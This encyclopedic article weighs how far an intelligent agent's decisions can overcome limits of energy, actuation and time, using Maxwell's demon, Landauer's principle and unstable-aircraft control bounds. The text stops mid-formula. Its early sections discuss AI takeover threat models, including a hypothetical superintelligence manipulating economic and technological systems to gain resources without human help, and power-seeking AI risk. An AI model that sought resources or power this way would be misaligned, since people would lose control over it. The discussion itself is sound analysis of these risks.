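# Physical resources and actuation as limits on what an intelligent system can change

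## Decisions, means and resources: the question and the terms

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A person, a company and a chess program are all agents. However well it chooses, an agent can change the world only through physical means, such as muscles, motors, fuel, tools, or other people who do what it asks. Engineers, economists and military thinkers have long asked how far good choices can make up for a shortage of these means. The question has become contested in AI because estimates of what a very capable AI system could do depend heavily on the answer.

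### From observation to effect

An agent changes the world in four steps. It observes, it decides, an actuator carries out the decision, and the surroundings respond. An actuator is any part or channel through which an agent acts on the world, such as a motor, a wing flap or a hired worker. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a physical system that can observe, intervene and store internal states. It treats the agent's memory, rate of computation and bandwidth to the environment as finite. Observing and deciding therefore have physical limits too, but the focus here is mostly on what happens after the decision.

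Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on an icy road when a jackknifed lorry blocks the whole road 40 metres ahead. The driver sees it at once and brakes as hard as the tyres' grip allows. The shortest possible stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. On dry asphalt, with μ around 0.8, the car would stop in about 12 metres. On ice, with μ around 0.1, it needs 98 metres, so it hits the lorry at about 38 km/h. The driver made the right decision and the brakes worked, but the friction between the tyres and the ice was too weak to stop the car in time.

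Decision quality is how close an agent's choices come to the best ones possible with its information and means. By that measure, this driver was faultless. The driver lacked resources, a term that covers the energy, materials, equipment, money and time an agent can spend on acting.

### Reachable sets and hostile environments

Control engineers describe the driver's predicament using a reachable set, which contains every state of the world that an agent could bring about with its present means, from a given starting point and within a given time, if it decided perfectly. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may observe, and a state is in the reachable set if at least one policy leads there in time. "Stationary, in front of the lorry" is in the set on dry asphalt but not on ice. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries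 Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a related term, control, for the set of actions that an agent can execute with its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. The reachable set contains the states that sequences of those actions can lead to.

Decision quality determines where in the reachable set an agent ends up, but it is easy to misjudge how far that set extends. If the lorry were replaced by a single stalled car, with the other lane free, braking would still fail. But if the driver used all of the same limited grip to steer, the car would move about 4 metres sideways in the 2.9 seconds before it reached the stalled car, enough to pass. A driver who considered only braking would wrongly conclude that the collision was unavoidable. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a given obstacle is unavoidable, like the lorry, or avoidable with a better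 decision, like the stalled car.

The environment may also be hostile, meaning that it pushes the state away from the agent's goal through chance disturbance, natural instability or deliberate opposition. Gusts of wind are chance disturbances, and an agent can keep some force in reserve for the worst of them. Instability means that a small error grows by itself, as with a pencil balanced on its point. In the simplest mathematical case, a deviation x grows at the rate λx, where λ is a constant, and the actuator can push it back at a rate of at most U. While x is smaller than U/λ, a good policy can return it to zero. Once x exceeds U/λ, the deviation grows faster than the actuator can reduce it, and no policy can bring x back to zero. A deliberate opponent is harder still to handle, because it can look for the most damaging reply to the agent's actions. An agent can count on reaching a state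 against an opponent only if it has a single policy that gets there whatever the opponent does.

The usual remedy is feedback, which means choosing each action based on a measurement of the current state. Correcting deviations while they are small lets a weak actuator stabilize a system that would otherwise need a strong one. Information therefore can substitute for force, but only up to the boundary just described.

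### Three questions in one

"Do good decisions suffice?" combines three questions that can have different answers in the same situation. The question of reach is whether the best policy attains the goal while the agent's means stay fixed. The question of acquisition is whether some policy can obtain the means the agent lacks. The question of time is whether the agent can obtain them in the time available. For the driver facing the lorry, the answer on reach is no. The answer on acquisition is yes, since studded tyres or chains that raised μ to 0.25 would stop the car in 39 metres. The answer on time is no, because fitting them takes far longer than three seconds, so the driver would have had to fit them beforehand.

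Acquisition matters so much because an agent's reachable set may include states in which it has more means than it started with, and from each of those states its reachable set is larger. One way to reach such states is amplification, the use of a small action to release or direct a much larger store of energy or effort that already exists. A crane operator can lift tonnes by moving a finger on the controls. The crane still needs a supply of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can become useful work, and almost none of it comes from the finger. Another way is indirect action, acting through people, organisations or machines that the agent does not own.

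Indirect action creates dependence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether that dependence could hold back a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human groups in nearly all cognitive work. Such a system would at first need humans for its resources, but the paper argues that it would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help, since it could manipulate existing economic and technological systems. The strength of this claim depends on what the system offers in exchange, whom it persuades, which machines it takes over, and whether anyone resists. The definition of superintelligence does not specify these details. A system could also have access to resources without being self-sufficient, which would require a set of machines that can maintain, power and replace itself without human labour.

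On time, Luuk offers a small model that makes one part of the problem exact. An agent searches a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive, and has to test each one it picks. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best available hypothesis; otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore

β + (1 − β)r.

The speed-up is this quantity for a cleverer agent divided by the same quantity for a duller one. If β is 0.9 for the cleverer agent and 0.1 for the duller one, the cleverer agent advances about 1.7 times as fast when half the hypotheses are productive, and 4.8 times as fast when one in ten is. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, the ratio approaches but never exceeds 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Choosing tests better does not make each test faster. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9.4 units of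 time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. Each test took a hundred times as long in the physical setting, but the two settings also differed in how rugged the search problem was.

The bound holds within the model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a more intelligent agent can choose better tests but cannot invent a quicker kind of test. Good researchers do invent quicker tests. The formula also gives no value of β for any actual person or machine, so the ceiling might be 2 or 1,000. The model still supports a floor on the time needed, because where progress requires a physical trial of fixed length, better choices reduce the number of trials but not the length of each. Growth has a different timescale, usually measured by doubling time, which is how long a growing stock, such as a population of robots, takes to become twice as large.

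### The argument from human dominance

People who expect intelligence to overcome a lack of means usually begin with the human species. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *The Power of Intelligence*, a July 2007 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Early humans had no claws, armour or venom. Their fingers could not cut stone, and their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal. An observer who judged species by their bodies would have dismissed the idea of humans building nuclear weapons or editing DNA as absurd, yet humans went on to do both. Yudkowsky credits the brain's capacity "to search paths through the great web of causality". When people object that an AI would have no money or weapons, he replies that humans did not find these lying about either, but invented them.

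The human ascent is strong evidence about acquisition, because a species went from almost no equipment to spacecraft without being handed the equipment. It is weaker evidence about time. Yudkowsky points out that an observer used to the speed of evolution would have expected humans to need millions of years more before they flew across continents. The pace of an older process is therefore a poor guide to the pace of a newer one. But the human ascent still took a very long time by human standards and drew on the labour of enormous numbers of people. Our ancestors also started with hands that could grip and throw, and with one another's help.

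*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more guarded version. Carlsmith accepts that something about human minds seems central to our control over the environment, and that building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is therefore playing with fire. But he calls the comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that much of our control over the environment comes from inherited culture and technology. Humans can also control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

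Carlsmith also restricts "intelligence" to abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and expressly excludes success in achieving objectives. If intelligence meant achieving objectives, "more intelligence brings more control" would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing from it about an agent that plans superbly but has no fuel.

### The case that means matter separately

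The opposing view holds that power also depends on things that intelligence does not supply. Luuk makes this an axiom: an agent that cannot act on the world or communicate has negligible external impact, however perfect its intelligence and knowledge. Few would dispute this extreme case, but almost no AI system built for use would fit it, since a system that cannot communicate is useless. The disagreement is over agents that have some means but are short of others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that additional reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, and that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. It suggests that poor integration with the real world may partly explain why generative AI has so far affected employment less than many people predicted. That may be so, but slow adoption by cautious firms would produce much the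 same employment figures.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the possible benefits of AI by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes an intermediate position that is probably the most useful one. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help once the planes have run out. One can likewise ask of any task how much being smarter would help, and what else is in short supply when intelligence is plentiful. Amodei lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and physical law.

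Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field limited by data. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so a brilliant newcomer might contribute little except a faster way to build the next accelerator. In his other example, CRISPR, the missing element was an idea. Biologists had known of this bacterial immune mechanism since the 1980s and already had many of the means to use it, but another 25 years passed before anyone saw that it could serve for general gene editing. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less so later, as it finds ways round all of them except physical law. He considers how quickly that happens the key question and tries to answer it field by field. In biology, he thinks discoveries on the scale of CRISPR could come at ten times the present rate or more if there were many more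 talented, creative researchers.

### Limits that hold for any superintelligence

Serious participants on either side rarely claim that an AI could do anything at all. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes slip into assuming otherwise. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), makes the same point at greater length. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. It then tabulates six limits that would bind even this system. Two concern what any computer can calculate or prove. The other four bear directly on action, and the right-hand column below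 relates them to the three questions.

| Limit in Genewein and colleagues | What it involves | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; a minimum energy cost for erasing information; ceilings on the speed of computation and on how much information a region can hold | Reach |
| Real time | Experiments run at the world's own pace where simulation is too imprecise, as with organisms, weather, economies and societies | Time |
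| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy exclude some arrangements of matter; building the others takes time, energy and materials | Reach, acquisition and time |
| Observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision limit both prediction and control | Reach |

In the caption to their table, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot easily use these limits to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve particular feats, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Part of the reason is that a limit can be exact and still do little to restrict what a system can achieve in practice. For instance, provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, yet programs play extremely strong chess without it.

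Similarly, knowing that building things takes time and energy does not rule out any particular project until someone has worked out how much of each the project needs and how much the agent can get. Genewein and colleagues do not make these estimates for robots. They acknowledge that the form and scale of an AI system's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, but treat forecasts of progress in general robotics as outside their scope.

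## Maxwell's demon: how much energy information can replace

Physicists can calculate how much energy a piece of information can replace. The problem goes back to an 1867 letter from James Clerk Maxwell to his fellow physicist Peter Guthrie Tait. Maxwell imagined a gas in two chambers at the same temperature, with a tiny trapdoor between them and a being, soon nicknamed the demon, who could see individual molecules. By opening and closing the door at the right moments, the demon collects the fast molecules on one side and the slow ones on the other. This heats one chamber and cools the other, so an engine running between them could do work.

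This appears to break the second law of thermodynamics. In one formulation, the law forbids any machine whose only effect, over repeated cycles, is to turn heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work. For example, a ship cannot power itself just by cooling the sea. The demon has perfect information, makes perfect decisions and needs almost no actuator, because the door can be arbitrarily light. If the scheme worked, good decisions could replace fuel entirely. Physicists took more than a century to settle why it fails, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) recounts.

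### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to an engine made of a box with a single molecule in it. The box is in contact with surroundings at temperature T, so the molecule gains and loses energy as it bounces off the walls. One cycle of the engine runs as follows.

1. The operator slides a thin wall into the middle of the box, which in the ideal case takes no work. The molecule is now in the left half or the right half, with equal probability.
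2. The operator measures which half the molecule is in, and so gains one bit of information.
3. The operator attaches a weight to the wall by a pulley, on whichever side makes the weight rise when the wall moves towards the empty half.
4. The molecule keeps hitting the wall and pushes it slowly to the far end, lifting the weight. Each push costs the molecule some energy, which it regains from the surroundings.
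5. The operator removes the wall, and the box is as it was at the start.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the gas expands from half the box to the whole of it gives

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

This is a maximum, which the engine approaches only if the wall moves very slowly. The bit contains no energy. According to *Information Thermodynamics* (2011), the work comes from the random thermal motion of the surroundings, which the operator can channel in one direction by knowing where the molecule is.

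At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, one bit of information can yield at most kT ln 2 of work, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting one gram by one metre takes about 0.01 joules, which would require about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ bits, each measured and used perfectly. Storing those bits would take about 430 million gigabytes of memory. Burning one gram of sugar releases about 17,000 joules, over a million times as much energy as the lift requires.

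### Why the demon gains nothing overall

Even this tiny yield would break the second law if the operator could collect it with no other effect. Szilard accepted that entropy must rise somewhere in the cycle, but he did not say where. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what is known about a system. Léon Brillouin argued in 1951 that the measurement causes the rise. Most physicists now accept a different answer, which came from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, two researchers at IBM.

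Landauer's principle, from 1961, is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) give a short derivation in *Information and thermodynamics*. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and therefore no entropy. Since total entropy cannot fall on average, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

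After one cycle of Szilard's engine, the box has returned to its starting condition, but the operator's memory still records "left" or "right". The operator has to clear it before the next cycle, which takes at least as much work as the engine produced. An operator who starts with a large blank memory can postpone the clearing until the memory is full. Blank memory then serves as a small store of free energy, equivalent to kT ln 2 per bit, which is used up as the memory fills.

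Bennett showed that the measurement need not dissipate energy. Copying a molecule's position into a blank memory is logically reversible: no two starting situations lead to the same result, so the copying can always be undone. A slow enough mechanism can therefore do it with arbitrarily little dissipation. If both measuring and computing can be done this way, the second law can hold only if erasing the memory must dissipate energy. The physicist Oliver Penrose reached the same conclusion independently.

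The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that the operator never needs to erase an unknown bit. A program could have separate branches for "left" and "right". At the end of the "right" branch the memory certainly holds R, so the program can change R to L by a fixed, reversible step and start again. Bennett replies in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that both branches then jump back to the same first instruction. Each branch is reversible on its own, but once they have merged, nothing in the machine shows which one it came from. The merger therefore erases the bit, and the machine must dissipate energy at that step.

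Bennett finds more merit in another of their objections, that Landauer's principle follows from the second law and so cannot independently prove that the demon must fail. He agrees that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law, but says it still explains which step requires energy. The dispute continues, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) defends the older view. The outcome makes little difference to an agent short of energy, since the complete cycle yields no net work on either account.

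### Experiments on single particles

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first working engine of Szilard's type, reported in *Information heat engine* (2010). They pinned a joined pair of polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, to the glass ceiling of a liquid-filled chamber so that the pair could only rotate. An electric field gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with steps comparable to kT. Random kicks from the liquid moved the pair down a step more often than up one.

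Every 44 milliseconds a camera and a computer measured the pair's angle. If the pair had drifted into a favourable region, the computer switched the field so that the beads were unlikely to slip back. Otherwise it did nothing. The pair climbed the staircase when the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds, but went down when it reacted too late.

The beads were in the favourable region in about 6 per cent of cycles, so each measurement yielded an average of 0.32 bits of information, which could have supplied at most 0.22 kT. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the switching put in, an efficiency of 28 per cent. At that rate the engine would need over 50 billion years to collect enough energy to lift one gram by one metre. Toyabe and colleagues acknowledge that the demon in their experiment was a set of ordinary laboratory devices, including computers, which consumed energy to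 produce the gain.

Bérut and colleagues tested how much heat erasing a bit releases, in an experiment first reported in 2012. A laser beam switching rapidly between two points held a silica bead, two micrometres across, in one of two neighbouring energy wells. The bead's position stored the bit, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the chamber so that the water dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the force on it.

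The heat fell as the erasure became slower, roughly as kT ln 2 + B/τ, where τ is the duration of the push and B is about 8 kT-seconds. A ten-second push therefore released about 1.5 kT of heat. Fitting the limit for very slow erasure to the data gave 0.72 kT, against a prediction of 0.69 kT. But the complete procedure never succeeded more than about 95 per cent of the time, and the heat had to be averaged over only those runs in which the push had moved the bead to the correct side.

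A later test removed this weakness and added a control. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a camera to locate a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds and electrodes to push it as if it were in a landscape with two wells. This let them make the barrier between the wells high enough for complete erasure. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT per bit. In the control, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the landscape, so the particle could finish on either side. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The comparison is the best evidence that the work is needed to merge two possible states into one, and not to move the barrier. Single runs in both erasure experiments sometimes took less work than the limit, which applies only to the average.

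More recent work has extended these tests to quantum systems. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a confirmation at the level of a single atom. Measuring a quantum system can itself put energy into it, so *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) tracks this input separately. It also includes the energy needed for reset when calculating the engine's efficiency.

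Everyday computers use far more energy per bit operation than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) puts ordinary chip logic at about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit operation, about 350,000 times that limit. A computer running a Szilard engine would dissipate that much energy in a single logic step to gain one bit's worth of work. This excess determines how much electricity AI systems use far more than Landauer's limit does.

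### What feedback adds to blind action

Most controllers, such as thermostats and autopilots, use information to bring a system from an uncertain state into a definite one, not to extract energy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that this use also has a limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

They measure uncertainty by Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin known to show heads has none. Control reduces the entropy of a system by some amount ΔH. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller uses feedback. The theorem is

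ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the reduction that feedback achieves, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction that blind action can achieve with the same actuator. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's setting C, which is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. Each bit the sensor gathers can therefore improve on blind action by at most one bit.

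The proof starts with the controller's reading, which reduces the average uncertainty about the state by I(X;C). The controller then acts like a blind one that starts with fewer possibilities, so its action can remove at most ΔH_open more. Forgetting the reading afterwards cannot make the outcome more certain, so the limit also holds for the system considered alone.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that is in state 0 or state 1, like a coin on a table. The goal is to have it end in state 0. Suppose both states are equally likely at the start and the controller can only leave the coin alone or turn it over.

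| Controller | Information gathered (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) | Reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves or turns the coin without looking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks with a perfect sensor, turns if 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks with a sensor that errs one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Has a different actuator, which forces either state to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The actuator in the last row needs no information, because it works like the push that erased the bit stored by Bérut and colleagues' bead. Like that push, it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Turning a coin over can in principle use no energy, but the controller then has a record to clear. Information can therefore replace a forceful actuator, but at this scale it saves at most kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

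In this bound, ΔH_open must be the best blind reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one, as Touchette and Lloyd specify in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One lever tips cups 1 and 2 into cup 1 and leaves the others alone. Another tips cups 3 and 4 into cup 1 but moves the contents of cups 1 and 2 to cups 3 and 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes only half a bit of uncertainty. With one bit of information, on which pair of cups holds the marble, a controller can choose the right lever and remove all two bits, which is more than the half bit and the one bit combined. The bound still holds because the first lever removes a full bit when the marble is known to be in the first pair, so ΔH_open is one bit.

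Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that, with repeated feedback, a reading that repeats what earlier readings revealed does not reduce the system's entropy further. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the system is in the intended state. If the sensor in the coin example were always wrong, the controller would still remove the whole bit of entropy, but it would leave the coin in state 1 every time.

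### A poor fuel but a good switch

The theorem limits how much certainty a bit can provide, but not the energy involved. Suppose a small electric hoist, powered by an AA battery, is ready to lift the gram from the earlier example. One bit, "lift" or "wait", determines whether the gram goes up, whereas Szilard's engine needed 3.4 × 10¹⁸ bits to lift it. The battery holds roughly 10,000 joules, in principle enough for a million lifts. This is amplification, as with the crane operator's finger, and the battery supplies all the energy for the lift.

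Thermal noise sets a practical minimum for the trigger's energy, because a switch that is too sensitive goes off by itself. In Bérut and colleagues' trap, random kicks carried the bead over a barrier of about 8 kT after some 3,000 seconds on average, and over a barrier of 2.2 kT after about 10 seconds. Since the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, roughly 20 kT would hold the bead for ten years. Pushing it over such a barrier takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a lift of 0.01 joules requires around 10¹⁷ times as much energy as its trigger. According to Jun and colleagues, living things use 10 to 100 kT to sense their surroundings and make decisions. Machines usually get from signal to effect in several stages. For example, a transistor might control the current that closes a relay, which starts a motor. Each stage needs its own energy supply, and the signal stops at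 any stage that has none.

An unstable system can also amplify small actions. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation, x → rx(1 − x), that produces chaotic sequences of numbers when r is 3.7825. The equation maps one value of x, about 0.7355, to itself, but any deviation from that value grows. Their controller waited until x came close to this value, then adjusted r in proportion to the remaining error, by no more than about 2 per cent. This kept x in place for a hundred steps, and the chaos returned as soon as the controller stopped. The equation does not involve energy, but the controller saved effort in the same way, because the system's own motion brought x to the target. To hold x there, the controller had to gather information at least as fast as the chaos created uncertainty. It could not control x outside the narrow range in which it acted, much as limited force restricts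 what a machine can control.

A system can contain a large amount of energy that amplification cannot use. A cubic metre of room air contains about 250,000 joules of thermal energy, enough to lift one gram by a metre 25 million times. But none of it can do work while the air is in equilibrium with its surroundings, which is why the demon was limited to kT ln 2 per bit. Six grams of petrol hold about as much energy, and in air a spark can release it. Some systems fall between these extremes. Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines*, propose running information engines in active systems, whose parts consume their own fuel, as swimming bacteria do. Such an engine could draw on free energy already in the system.

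The agent must also be able to reach the trigger and direct the energy it releases. A spark in an open can of petrol starts a fire, but making the burning petrol move a car takes an engine that someone built beforehand. An opponent, if there is one, can lock the switch, drain the tank or use the fuel first. So an estimate of what a clever agent with little energy of its own could do has to begin with how large the energy stores around it are, what machinery is attached to them, and who controls the switches.

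## Aircraft with limited force and energy: what a perfect controller can recover

An unstable system amplifies errors as readily as small deliberate actions, so a controller has to correct errors before they grow too large for the force it can apply. On 8 August 1993, during a festival in central Stockholm, a JAS 39 Gripen fighter became uncontrollable within about two and a half seconds because its controls could not keep up. The Gripen is unstable by design, which can make an aircraft lighter and more agile. If nothing corrects a small change in the angle of its nose, the change grows. Human reactions are too slow to prevent this, so a computer continually moves the control surfaces (the hinged parts of the wings and the small foreplanes) to hold the aircraft steady. The pilot's commands go through the same computer to the same surfaces.

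According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) by Statens haverikommission, Sweden's accident investigation board, the pilot was leaving a slow, steep left turn at 270 metres. He pushed the stick right to level the wings, briefly reaching the end of its travel. The aircraft rolled faster than it had in practice and overshot. When he corrected to the left, the control surfaces moved at their maximum speed but still lagged behind the commands. The lag grew and each correction arrived too late, which made the aircraft oscillate in both roll and pitch.

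The pilot then pulled back sharply to raise the nose. Because of the lag, the computer was also pushing the nose up at that moment. The nose rose so fast that the deflection needed to stop it increased faster than the surfaces could move, and eventually exceeded their mechanical limit. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward, to no effect. The aircraft was too low to recover, so he ejected, unhurt, 6.2 seconds after he had begun to level out. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor. A warning that the surfaces had reached their maximum speed came on only after he had lost control, partly because engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms.

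Statens haverikommission blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver. The manufacturer, Saab, had known that the aircraft could stall in this way but had judged that no pilot would fly it in a way that caused a stall. Until shortly before the end, gentler commands would probably have kept the aircraft flyable, but after that no command could have saved it. NATO's aerospace research group, AGARD, observed that the power and responsiveness of modern control systems make them prone to such problems, since delays and saturated actuators can upset them.

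Saab redesigned the Gripen's control software after the crash, this time successfully, and had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. In *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) explain that Saab put limiters in the software to stop the hydraulics from reaching their maximum speed. A saturated limiter also introduces lag, so they worked on compensating for it.

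### The recovery bound

This was the second Gripen crash. The same pilot had survived the first, in February 1989. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, used the first crash as an example that December in the IEEE Control Systems Society's first *Bode Lecture*. In the published version, *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) warns that a controller with limited force can stabilize an unstable system only locally, meaning from states that are not too far from the target. This applies whether the limit is on how far an actuator can move or how fast.

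The simplest unstable system shows why. Let x be the distance in metres from where an aircraft should be, and let it change at the rate

x′ = ax + bu, with u between −1 and 1.

Here a is the rate at which deviations grow, b is the actuator's full strength, and the controller chooses u, which sets how much of that strength to use and in which direction. When the controller corrects a positive deviation at full strength, x′ = ax − b, which is negative only while x < b/a. This is the boundary U/λ from the earlier example of instability. The same limit applies to negative deviations, so recovery requires |x| < b/a, even for a controller that knows x exactly and acts without delay.

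If a is 2 per second and b is 1 metre per second, the bound is 0.5 metres. Under full correction, the deviation after t seconds is

x(t) = b/a + (x₀ − b/a)eᵃᵗ,

where x₀ is the deviation at the start. From 0.49 metres, the aircraft is back on target in about two seconds. From 0.51 metres, with the same perfect controller, it is 4.5 metres away after three seconds and still accelerating. At exactly 0.5 metres, the controller can hold the aircraft where it is but never bring it back.

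A growth rate of 2 per second is realistic. Stein estimates 1.5 to 2 per second for the final power surge at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. In his simplified account, the control system drove in all three available banks of control rods at maximum speed, but their effect was too weak and too slow to stop the surge. The operators had earlier withdrawn most of the rods and switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Later investigators also found that the rods' graphite tips strengthened the reaction at first. Better decisions earlier that night would have prevented the accident, but by the last seconds the operators had no means to stop it.

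### Disturbances and forecasts

A disturbance, such as wind, may also push the aircraft at up to D metres per second in either direction. In the worst case it always pushes outwards, so under full correction the deviation changes at the rate ax − b + D, and the bound falls to (b − D)/a. With D = 0.6, the bound is 0.2 metres. Once D reaches b, the controller cannot guarantee recovery from any deviation. A disturbance slightly stronger than the actuator can push the aircraft away even from x = 0.

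This limit applies when the disturbance can respond to what the controller does. If the controller can forecast the disturbance, it can sometimes withstand a stronger push. Suppose it knows that a gust of 1.2 metres per second will soon push the aircraft in the positive direction. It can move the aircraft to x = −0.3 metres beforehand, where the system's own instability pushes in the negative direction at 0.6 metres per second, so the actuator has to supply only the remaining 0.6. When the gust ends, the aircraft is still within 0.5 metres of the target and can return. The same manoeuvre would be a mistake against an opponent that could reverse its push as soon as it saw the aircraft move, because the opponent's push and the instability would together exceed the actuator's full strength.

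### What faster decisions can win back

If there is again no disturbance, but the controller takes half a second to act, the deviation grows by a factor of e²ˣ⁰·⁵, or about 2.7, before the correction starts. The initial deviation must therefore be within about 0.18 metres to be within 0.5 metres when the correction starts. The table compares the effects of delay, disturbance and actuator strength when a is 2 per second.

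| Actuator strength b (m/s) | Worst disturbance D (m/s) | Delay (s) | Largest recoverable deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

For the controller with a half-second delay, eliminating the delay raises the limit to 0.50 metres, while doubling the actuator's strength raises it only to 0.37. Faster decisions can't raise the limit any further, but a stronger actuator raises it even for a controller with no delay. Extra strength helps disproportionately against a disturbance. When the disturbance D is 0.6, doubling the actuator's strength b from 1 to 2 raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.7 metres.

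A slow actuator adds a delay that no decision can remove. If the actuator in the example takes one second to go from neutral to full correction, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 metres, even if the controller reacts instantly. If the actuator starts fully deflected in the wrong direction, it needs two seconds to reach full correction, and the aircraft cannot be recovered even from x = 0. The nose-up command in Stockholm had a similar effect, because the Gripen's surfaces could not move instantly and first had to undo the movement that the pilot and the computer had both just ordered.

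### The X-29 and the limits of design

Engineers can also ask how well a controller performs inside the recoverable region. Stein describes the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, whose deviations in pitch grew at a rate of up to 6 per second. He compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on a fingertip. Most people can balance a longer stick, but one this short falls too quickly for them to correct.

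Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances and magnifies that of others, depending on their frequency. Engineers call the factor by which it does so the sensitivity, S. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves a disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a rule that constrains every controller. For an aircraft with one unstable motion, under mild technical conditions, it is

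∫ ln|S| dω = πa,

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω and a is again the growth rate. For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero. Any improvement at some frequencies must therefore come with a deterioration at others, and for an unstable aircraft the deterioration is larger. Stein likens the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

In theory, a designer could spread the deterioration thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Real hardware responds reliably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. If the deterioration has to fit below that frequency, the smallest achievable peak in sensitivity is roughly

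exp[(πa + Ω₁)/Ωₐ],

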